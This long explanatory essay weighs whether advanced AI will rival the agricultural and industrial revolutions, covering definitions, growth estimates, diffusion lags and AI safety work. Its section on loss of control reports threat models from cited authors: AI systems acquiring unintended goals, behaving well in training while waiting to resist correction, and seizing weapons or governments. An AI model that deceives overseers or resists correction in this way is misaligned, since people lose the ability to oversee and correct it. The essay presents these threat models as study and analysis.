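# Whether advanced AI compares with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and what that asks of AI safety workers

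## What is being compared, and who AI safety workers are

The shifts to farming and to industry are the two largest changes so far in how people produce what they live on. Foragers in several parts of the world began farming, starting about 12,000 years ago, and factories, coal and steam power spread from Britain in the eighteenth century. Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to bring a third change on that scale. Others expect a change closer in importance to electricity or the computer, and some doubt that the comparison helps anyone think clearly.

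Companies, governments and charities employ a small group of people to find and reduce the dangers of advanced AI. If the technology could remake the world as farming did, do they owe the public more than ordinary good work? This became a public matter in September 2026. On September 9, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention in the following days, which grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. By early October, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns on AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

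The size of a change and the duties of the people close to it are separate matters. Someone could accept that AI will matter as much as steam power did and still think that a person who tests AI models owes the public the same duties a crash-test engineer owes drivers.

### What farming and industry changed

Farming let the same land feed far more people. The world held a few million foragers before it, and probably more than two hundred million people by the first century CE. The average person gained much less, because most of the extra food went to feeding a larger population. Farming also changed how people lived. Families stayed in one place and worked fields, and draught animals added to human muscle. Rulers could tax stored grain to pay soldiers and scribes, and states and cities followed.

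After industrialisation began, population and output per person rose together. The world's population grew from about one billion in 1800 to about six billion in 2000, and most people in 2000 were much richer than their ancestors. Coal and then oil replaced muscle and wood as the main sources of energy. Work moved from fields to factories and offices. The countries that industrialised first could defeat almost any country that had not industrialised.

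Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to put numbers on this. In 2017 Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, listed aspects of human wellbeing and looked for a measure of each that reached back to 1000 BCE. He settled on six:

- life expectancy at birth
- output (GDP) per person
- the share of people in extreme poverty
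- the energy each person captures per day as food, fuel and materials
- war-making capacity
- the share of people living in democracies

Although the list is about wellbeing, Muehlhauser included war-making capacity as a stand-in for technological power in general. He reasoned that a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods there.

All six measures changed little for most of three thousand years, then improved sharply soon after 1800. Average life expectancy varied by perhaps five years before industrialization, and by 2000 its peak was about 36 years above the pre-industrial peak. World output per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times to 1800, then reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. These measures changed far less at any other time in recorded history. Even the Black Death, which killed nearly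 a tenth of humanity by Muehlhauser's estimate, did not change the long-term trend in any of them.

The data behind Muehlhauser's charts are thinner than they look. He found no long-run figures for happiness or the quality of social life, and gave up an attempt to chart slavery. The early parts of the life-expectancy and poverty lines are guesses drawn as smooth curves, and the energy and war-making figures cover only the most developed parts of East and West. He also assumed that the Industrial Revolution caused what came after it, which he thought "quite plausibly wrong". That assumption matters because, on his figures, more than nine-tenths of the rise in output per person between 1800 and 2000 came after 1900, in the age of electricity, engines and computers. Comparing AI with the British events of 1760 to 1830 therefore sets a much lower standard than comparing it with everything that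 followed from them.

There is hardly any data for measuring the effects of the agricultural revolution, which mostly happened before written records. Muehlhauser left it out of his charts for this reason, though he thought it the best candidate for a change similar in size to the industrial revolution. In practice, then, claims that AI compares with "the agricultural or industrial revolution" rest on the comparison with the industrial revolution.

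### What "transformative AI" means

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He wanted a way to choose which causes to fund, and began by asking how large an impact a cause could conceivably have. He thought AI might have an impact comparable to the largest events in history, while most other causes could not.

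Because that wording leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with three routes, any one of which would do:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of this size.
- AI systems could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of total wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
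- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. A system might meet the jobs test in a laboratory but not bring about the transition, because law or habit keeps it out of most workplaces.

Karnofsky also meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Transformative AI might do neither. For example, a system that could only read papers, form hypotheses and design experiments would qualify if it sped up science enough. Later writers have not always used the term this loosely. *Redistributive Policies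 for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) gives Karnofsky's definition alongside a far stricter one, under which machines do every economically valuable task better than humans.

In 2019 Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who met the definition misunderstood it, taking the term too weakly. He put this down partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a business phrase that sounds similar but usually means something much milder. People who use the phrase count electrification and computing as the second and third revolutions, and on Muehlhauser's charts both are small beside the change after 1800. His complaint is fair as an account of what Open Philanthropy meant, but it depends on the choice, already described, to credit the first industrial revolution with the growth of the twentieth century.

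Much of the confusion goes away if we use the economists' term for the milder sense, "general-purpose technology". This means a technology that is used across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, such as steam power, electricity or computers. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) argues that AI is one, because it could affect every sector, improves quickly and has already led to a wide range of applications. A person can accept all of that and still doubt that AI is comparable to the agricultural revolution.

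*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes a scale for how much AI could change society, and a revised version of the paper has three levels. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently change one important part of life, as nuclear weapons changed relations between great powers with little effect on the wider economy. Transformative AI, the middle level, would have as much impact as a general-purpose technology such as electricity. Radically transformative AI would compare with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for what this scale calls radically transformative AI.

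Steam is hard to place on the scale because it was a general-purpose technology like electricity, yet it helped start a change of the highest level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open why it went further. They suspect that revolutions of the highest level come from clusters of technologies working together with social conditions. They think AI may be unusual because it is less a single invention than a method that yields many, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning. If they are right, nobody can tell a technology's level in its early years by looking only at the technology itself.

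Economists have proposed thresholds based on economic growth. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines AI as transformative if it raises growth in total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average, according to the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, the usual measure of technical progress. An earlier draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), lists a stricter test that others had suggested, growth in total output of at least 30% a year. That is about ten times the average rate of the industrial age, and economists often use it as the threshold for "explosive growth".

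### Five claims in one phrase

"Comparable in magnitude" can mean that a change is as large as the Industrial Revolution, as fast, as lasting, as good or bad for people, or as certain to happen. People switch between these meanings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Muehlhauser's charts are meant to convey the size of changes, and they are most useful for showing how much two important changes can differ. A cure for every cancer would add about 2.8 years to life expectancy in the United States, according to a figure he cites, while world life expectancy rose by about 36 years after industrialisation. But the size of a change depends on what one measures, since nuclear weapons changed war enormously while barely affecting output per person.

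Speed is a different quantity, and Karnofsky's definition does not include it. The 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues attributes to him a transition on the scale of the earlier revolutions that happens in a much shorter time; the part about time is their addition. It is an easy slip to make, because so much of the worry about AI concerns pace. The arithmetic shows what it adds. At a growth rate *g*, output multiplies by *M* in ln(*M*) / ln(1 + *g*) years:

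| Growth per year | Doubles in | Grows tenfold in | Grows 33-fold in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 116 years | 176 years |
| 5% | 14 years | 47 years | 71 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 24 years | 37 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years | 13 years |

The last column uses roughly the multiple by which world output per person rose between 1800 and 2000. At 2% a year, that rise takes most of two centuries, long enough for several generations to build schools, unions, pensions and safety laws in response. At 30%, it would be complete before a child born at the start left school. The table also shows why size alone is a poor test, since an economy that keeps growing at 2% will be ten times larger in 116 years without any revolution. The economists' two thresholds are far apart. Where productivity has been growing at 1% a year, three to five times that is 3% to 5%, which would be remarkably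 fast but still far below 30%.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat permanence as the core of transformative change at every level. They call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. Electricity meets this standard, since removing it now would shut down hospitals and trade and kill a great many people. The Black Death was huge and fast, but it was not transformative by this standard because the long-run trends resumed. A change can also become permanent well before it becomes large. In a footnote to his 2019 note, Muehlhauser suggests that the effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead. If AI follows that pattern, the decisions that settle the outcome could come years before AI has any visible effect on growth statistics.

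None of the definitions requires the change to be good. Karnofsky's third route, through surveillance or weapons, is mostly bad, and many archaeologists think that early farmers ate worse and fell ill more often than the foragers before them. Muehlhauser also considered what would cause a "reverse industrial revolution", a catastrophe that returned human wellbeing to its level before 1760. There is no example in recorded history. He guessed that he would start to worry seriously at the loss of about 15% of the world's population. To get this figure, he multiplied the combined death toll of the First World War and the 1918 influenza by four and rounded down, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. He added that a lasting global dictatorship could do the same damage with far fewer deaths.

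A claim about size also differs from a stakes claim, which is about how much good or harm depends on how people handle a technology. A change could be vast but turn out much the same whatever anyone did, in which case working on it would be pointless, even though it would matter to the people living through it. Most arguments about what AI safety workers should do depend on the stakes claim, which the historical comparison does not establish.

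In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, with only moderate confidence. He was highly confident only that careful study would put the chance at 1% or more. Those estimates were enough for him to make AI a priority, but they fell far short of a prediction that it would happen. Economists also study transformative AI without predicting it. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that the organisers of a September 2025 conference asked participants to "suspend disbelief" and start by assuming that such AI exists. The resulting papers work out the consequences of that assumption, so anyone who cites them as forecasts has misread them.

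### AI safety workers and professional duty

An AI safety worker is anyone whose job is to find, reduce or report the dangers of advanced AI. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, and for signs that they deceive users. Auditors check whether a company keeps its safety promises, and officials write and enforce the rules. Much of this work is oversight, which means checking what AI systems and their developers do and being able to correct it.

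Some of these people work at the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at independent testing organisations such as METR, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or at universities and charities. An evaluator inside a company may see a model months before the public does, but she is employed by the firm whose product she might need to criticise. A university researcher can usually publish freely, but often has to work with the access companies grant.

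There are few AI safety workers. Olson (2026) wrote in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 staff, or 3.4%. The count is rough because there is no agreed definition of a safety worker. A security engineer who protects a model's files from theft arguably qualifies, and so does a researcher whose methods make a model both safer and easier to sell.

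A professional duty is an obligation that comes with a role. A passer-by who notices a crack in a bridge would do well to report it, but few people would blame her if she had never looked for one. The engineer whom the city hired to inspect the bridge has to look, has to know what a dangerous crack looks like, and has to report it even if the report embarrasses the city. He has these duties because he took the job and other people cross the bridge assuming that someone is doing it, not because he is a better person than she is. The role also limits his duty, since nobody expects him to inspect every bridge in the country.

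Unlike engineers and doctors, most AI safety workers have no licence and no professional code that puts such duties in writing. Cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide to fellowships and residencies for people outside the usual hiring routes, notes that most of these programmes require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. That openness has helped a young field to grow. It also means that two evaluators in the same office may have trained in different disciplines, taken no professional oath, and have quite different ideas about whom they work for.

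## The view that AI will match or exceed the Industrial Revolution

People who expect AI to match or exceed the Industrial Revolution usually begin with the supply of human thought. Steam engines and tractors took over much of the work of muscles, but people still had to run the machines and invent the next ones, and the number of people who can do that grows slowly. Machines that could also do the thinking would remove this limit. The argument has four premises:

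1. AI comes to do most mental work, including scientific research.
2. Once an AI system can do a job, companies can quickly run many copies of it, without waiting for people to grow up and train.
3. AI researchers produce better technology, including better AI, so research speeds up further research.
4. The results reach the physical economy as robots, factories, power plants and medicines.

Anyone who accepts all four has good reason to expect an economic change at least as large as the one after 1800, and much faster.

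### The "most important century"

Karnofsky set out the best-known version of this argument in 2021. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, he argued that the twenty-first century could matter more to humanity than any other, because AI could speed up science so much. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he called this kind of AI PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is any system or set of systems that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. For example, one AI might write papers while another checked designs for errors and a third managed both. Neither PASTA nor his definition of transformative AI requires artificial general intelligence.

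Karnofsky's case rests on a feedback loop. For most of history, more food supported more people, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas produced more food. He thinks the loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. The date is imprecise, since population kept growing long after 1800, but birth rates did fall as countries grew rich. PASTA would restore the loop, because people could turn extra resources into more AI systems, which would have more ideas, including ways to build AI more cheaply. Ordinary computers have not done this because they help with only some steps in research, and humans do the rest at human speed.

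Karnofsky uses "most important" to describe the long-term stakes as well as fast growth. He thinks explosive scientific progress could soon lead to a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy and lasts for a very long time, perhaps made up of "digital people", conscious minds that run as software. People alive now could then affect huge numbers of future people. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, he calls his view both optimistic and pessimistic, and neither, because the same events could turn out very well or very badly. He asks readers to be vigilant rather than act quickly, since many well-meant steps might make things worse.

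Karnofsky knew that many readers would find this too wild to take seriously, and he replied that the present is already strange. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for only a short stretch of history, and the galaxy does not contain enough atoms to sustain that rate for another 10,000 years. This is a good reason to doubt that today's growth rate will last, but a much weaker reason to expect growth to speed up this century, since it could also slow down. For the timing, Karnofsky relied on estimates of when people could afford to train AI models as large as a human brain, and on a survey of AI researchers. Both suggested that something like PASTA was more likely than not by 2100. He admitted that there was no established field of AI forecasting whose experts could check such estimates.

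### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar argument with more arithmetic. They conclude that once AI does as much research as all human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress would probably take less than ten years. For comparison, the century after 1925 brought penicillin, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons, computers and the internet.

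"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimated in early 2025 that the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold. Together, these trends allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4%. If there were 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts, and their number grew at that rate, they would outnumber the world's ten million or so human researchers within a year and a half, and all eight billion people about two years after that.

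More researchers do not bring progress in proportion. They duplicate each other's work, so MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a hundred times the effort in a year brings only about thirty times the progress. Ideas also get harder to find. The effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at roughly the same pace. An equation from growth economics includes both effects:

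growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplication, and −2.4 for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The authors then work out how much research a century in a decade would take:

- On the ordinary path, research effort grows 4% a year, so technology grows 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.
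- For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times.
- To hold that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow 40% a year, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years.
- Altogether, effort has to rise about 620-fold.

Without the sudden jump at the start, research effort would have to double roughly every year. In the paper's conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year. The scenario assumes that a shortage of electricity stops companies from training larger models at the same time as AI matches human researchers, but models keep getting more efficient and companies keep adding computers to run them. Over the decade, research effort grows about ten-million-fold, which the equation converts into more than 300 years of progress.

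Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that these needs raise the required increase in mental work to about 10,000-fold, a thousandth of what their conservative scenario supplies. (At one point they put the conservative increase at ten-billion-fold, which does not match their own table, but the argument does not need the larger number.)

The conclusion is more fragile than that margin suggests. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different equation, prompted by the economist Phil Trammell, in which more and more research has to wait for experiments that must be done one after another. Ten million times the research effort then raises technological growth from 1.5% to only 19.6% a year, even if ideas never get harder to find. If ideas do get harder to find, they concede, the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear". The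 result therefore depends on how quickly extra research stops helping as effort rises ten-million-fold in ten years, and the historical record, a twentyfold rise over ninety years, is weak evidence about that.

The claim that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade is also mainly about speed. A hundred years of growth at 1.25% multiplies productivity by about 3.5, while output per person rose 33-fold after 1800. The two measures differ, since output per person also rises when people build more machines, but the gap is wide. The conservative scenario involves size as well as speed, because it has productivity rising about 50-fold.

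The conservative scenario does not require AI to improve itself, which MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as a separate possibility. In that case, AI systems that do research would find better algorithms, which would make them better researchers, and so on. Progress would keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the software's performance. If the first generation of these systems doubled performance and the next improved it only 1.5-fold, progress would soon fade. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of lasting acceleration at roughly even.

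The decade in question starts only when AI matches human researchers, which they think is fairly likely within ten or twenty years of 2025. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. The evidence in their paper came mostly from tests. One model scored barely above chance on doctoral-level science questions, and eighteen months later the best models beat the experts. They warned that such tests leave out much of real research, such as choosing a direction and waiting days for an experiment to finish. The same warning applies to their count of AI workers, because it uses the falling price of achieving the same test score, which only indirectly measures how much research a computer can do.

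They describe an "industrial explosion" in the physical economy. Factories have always needed people, so adding machines without adding workers eventually stops raising output much. If AI could direct the work and robots could do it, factories could build more robots and more factories without waiting for workers. They think output could then double every few years, or every few months. Energy would not limit this growth soon, since humanity uses the equivalent of about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They expect a slow start because people would have to build the first capable robots, and they compare the dexterity of the general-purpose robots of 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person.

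MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about how quickly people would have to make decisions. If the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about twenty minutes to choose a response. Legislatures, courts and human brains would not speed up tenfold even if technology did. The two accept that AI could still turn out to be only as important as the personal computer or the internet, but they recommend preparing anyway, because much of the preparation would waste little if an intelligence explosion never came.

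### "We Must Act Now"

Until recently, few leading economists publicly endorsed such claims. On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a statement that AI could bring a larger change than the Industrial Revolution. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR. Later that week, the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

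The 88-word statement opens with "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The signers write that this could cause "an unprecedented transformation of our economy, larger than the Industrial Revolution", and in far less time. They mention large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. They urge economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to steer the technology so that it complements people.

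The statement uses the words "may" and "could", so someone who thought such a transformation had one chance in twenty could sign in good faith. We therefore can't infer from the signatures how likely the signers think it is. In the organisers' announcement, Cunningham compared the situation to "driving in the fog". Still, the signatures show that economists who disagree about much else think the possibility is serious enough to prepare for. Paul Krugman signed, and so did Tyler Cowen, who is well to Krugman's right. The Decoder also lists Ben Bernanke and Joseph Stiglitz as signatories.

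Some signers have a commercial interest in the belief that AI will be momentous. Korinek is on leave from his university to lead economic research on transformative AI at Anthropic, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But commercial interest does not explain the signature of Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who in 2024 had published a low estimate of AI's effect on productivity.

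Acemoglu signed mainly because he wants to change the direction of AI. He wrote that the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence is a plan for "displacing humans from meaningful work", and that steering it elsewhere should come first. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy* reports that recent advances have made him more worried about disruption to office jobs, but that he still doubts AI will move as fast as its promoters expect. So his signature is weak evidence that he now expects another industrial revolution.

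John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, accepted that AI might have big effects but disputed that policymakers must therefore act. He objected that they would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and wrote that he was glad nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. Korinek answers that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so people who wait for certainty will act too late.

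### Loss of control and the Industrial Revolution as a lower bound

The statement describes an economic change and does not mention superintelligence or the possibility that people could lose control of AI. Some writers who compare AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions expect people to gain from it much as they gained from earlier tools. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, present AI as a third great transformation. They compare it to the invention of writing because it extends what people can do with their minds, and they expect it mainly to complement human thinking. Their formula for a "productivity revolution" requires AI to multiply output beyond some threshold, but it includes no value for that threshold, so it cannot show that AI has started one.

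Other people expect superintelligence, and they think it will change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In "From AGI to Superintelligence", chapter II of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that companies need to automate only AI research, because the automated researchers would then build superintelligence. That superintelligence would solve robotics, transform other sciences within years and probably give its owners a decisive military advantage.

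The change could be larger than any precedent because people might not remain in charge. Farming and industry gave some people power over others, but ploughs and steam engines had no aims of their own. Developers train AI systems by rewarding results, and they cannot easily tell what aims a system has picked up. Karnofsky imagines a system that earns rewards whenever its work happens to give it control of more electricity. It might come to seek electricity for its own sake, and people might not notice until it was powerful. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced many people who care more about status or enjoyment.

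People now correct an AI system when they see it behave badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this fails once AI can do things that people cannot follow. A system with the wrong aims might also behave well during training and wait until it could resist correction. If such systems could outthink and outnumber people, they might take control of weapons, computer networks and governments. Obedient AI with the same abilities could help a small group of people seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could happen earlier, since the people involved would already have some power.

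Output per person would be a poor measure of an AI transition on this scale. An economy could grow at 30% a year while people had no say in what it produced, or after they had died out. This is why people who fear losing control of AI often find the comparison with the Industrial Revolution too mild.

Their conclusion needs two claims beyond the four economic premises. AI systems would have to end up with aims that conflict with human interests, and people would have to fail to notice or stop them. Someone can expect explosive growth and reject both claims. But loss of control requires less than the economic argument in one respect, because AI could take power before robots and factories had changed the economy much. Leading companies have taken the danger seriously. Wright (2026), in *Economists Are Comparing the AI Boom to the Industrial Revolution*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both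 called for an international body to oversee advanced AI and slow it down if necessary, largely because AI might soon improve itself.

### Which premises the critics deny

Acemoglu doubts that AI will do most mental work soon. His 2024 estimate was low largely because he expected AI to take over only a small share of tasks profitably within ten years. The premise about copying attracts the fewest objections, since anyone with the files can duplicate software almost for free. People disagree about how many copies the available chips and electricity can support.

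Economists who stress bottlenecks, meaning tasks that nobody can yet speed up, deny that automated research would keep accelerating. A laboratory might design a thousand drugs in an afternoon and still need years to learn whether one of them is safe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", mainly deny that the results would spread quickly through the economy. They expect companies, hospitals and governments to take decades to reorganise around AI, as factories did with electricity, and they expect people to keep control of AI.

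Cochrane disputes none of the four premises, only what governments should do about them. Critics who find the historical comparison misleading can also accept all four. They doubt that "another industrial revolution" usefully describes what would follow.

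## The view that AI is a large but ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, count electricity and the internet as "normal", so a normal technology can still be important. They use the term to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how people should treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and reject the view of it as a separate species that might surpass humans.

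Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Karnofsky and MacAskill mainly about speed and control. AI that takes decades to change the world could be both transformative by Karnofsky's definition and normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) predicts that AI's effects will come slowly even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. Neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is therefore a reason to accept or reject this view, and hardly any laboratory result could disprove it. The evidence has to come from workplaces, markets and public institutions, and it arrives late.

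### Four stages from the laboratory to daily life

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed society into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. The table is based on Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
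| Application in products | An AI code editor | Turning an ability into something reliable | Studies of how much the product helps people |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning curves and safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and social norms | Economic statistics |

Building a useful product takes longer than people might expect from test scores. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work differs from answering exam questions. The product also has to be reliable, because a system that gets nine tasks in ten right saves little time if someone has to check all ten to find the mistake. In a February 2026 paper, Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposed measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability had lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

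People then have to learn when the product helps, and some products can improve only through use, which is partly why self-driving cars took decades. Adaptation is the least predictable stage because many people have to change together. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are now obvious. If these limits hold, faster invention will mostly add to the number of inventions that nobody has yet put to use.

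Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. They count ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in about two months as deployment, though many people take it as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. By their account, ChatGPT took roughly another year to reach 200 million users. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan's slides suggest that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

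Those figures are from 2025 or earlier. More recently, Carollo, Crane and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that adoption is growing rapidly, although most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a new AI ability can reach hundreds of millions of people almost at once, whereas families bought computers and internet connections gradually, as prices fell. They think this faster access has probably sped up diffusion only slightly, because habits and organisations still take as long to change as before.

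### How factories took up electricity

The main precedent for slow diffusion is the electrification of factories. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, described it in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer", when economists were asking why computers had raised measured productivity so little. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But in 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

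A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. Shafts and belts carried its power to every machine, so owners stacked several floors around the engine. At first, electricity changed this layout little. Owners bought motors to turn sections of the old shafting, with each motor driving a group of machines. They gained far more when they gave every machine its own motor, a system called "unit drive". They could then spread the machines across a single floor in the order of the work and construct lighter buildings, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

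David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why this took until the 1920s. Many owners had working factories powered by steam or water, and it did not pay to scrap them. Electricity from regional power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914, because of larger power stations and political changes that freed the companies from town-by-town regulation. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

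The gains came late. For about three decades, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

David and Wright credit changes in the labor market as well as electricity for the manufacturing gains of the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher than a decade before. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer, just as they were building new plants. Even so, total factor productivity in the whole private economy rose only about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year. Where productivity has been growing at 1% a year, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors' threshold for transformative AI implies growth of 3% to 5%. Electricity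 in its best decade would have met that threshold in manufacturing but not in the economy as a whole.

David later defended his comparison of computers with electrification against sceptics who thought the two had little in common. The comparison fits AI only in part. Much of the delay in electrification came from buildings and shafts that were too expensive to abandon, whereas most offices can use AI on computers they already own. Rules about who may sign a prescription or a building plan are more like the old factories as a source of delay, because a better AI model does not change them.

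The length of the delay has also varied. In *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, the economics writer Niall Kishtainy compares AI with three earlier general-purpose technologies. Britain had useful steam engines in the eighteenth century, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. Information technology raised productivity faster and by more than early steam had. Kishtainy thinks AI might act faster than earlier technologies, though perhaps not fast enough to justify the most optimistic growth forecasts. So there is good reason to expect a lag with AI, but little reason to expect it to last forty years again.

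Slow change can still hurt people badly. Kishtainy points out that output per worker rose in the early Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, catching up only after the mid-nineteenth century. In Manchester, hand-loom weavers worked eighteen-hour days for collapsing pay.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu put a number on the case for modest effects in a working paper of 2024, published the next year as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of the economy those tasks make up, multiplied by the average saving on them:

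gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu put the share at about 4.6% and the saving at about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives the working paper's upper limit for the rise in total factor productivity, 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He expected total output to rise by about 1% over the decade, while Goldman Sachs had predicted 7%, according to MIT Sloan.

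Both inputs relied on the AI systems of 2023 or earlier. For the 4.6%, Acemoglu used a 2023 study of which tasks language models could help with to estimate that about a fifth of the economy's tasks were exposed to AI. He then assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate just under a quarter of those within ten years, a fraction he borrowed from research on computer vision. The 14.4% came from experiments in which early AI assistants helped people write documents or answer customers. The assistants saved about 27% of labour costs on average, which is about 14.4% of all costs because labour makes up only a little over half of the total.

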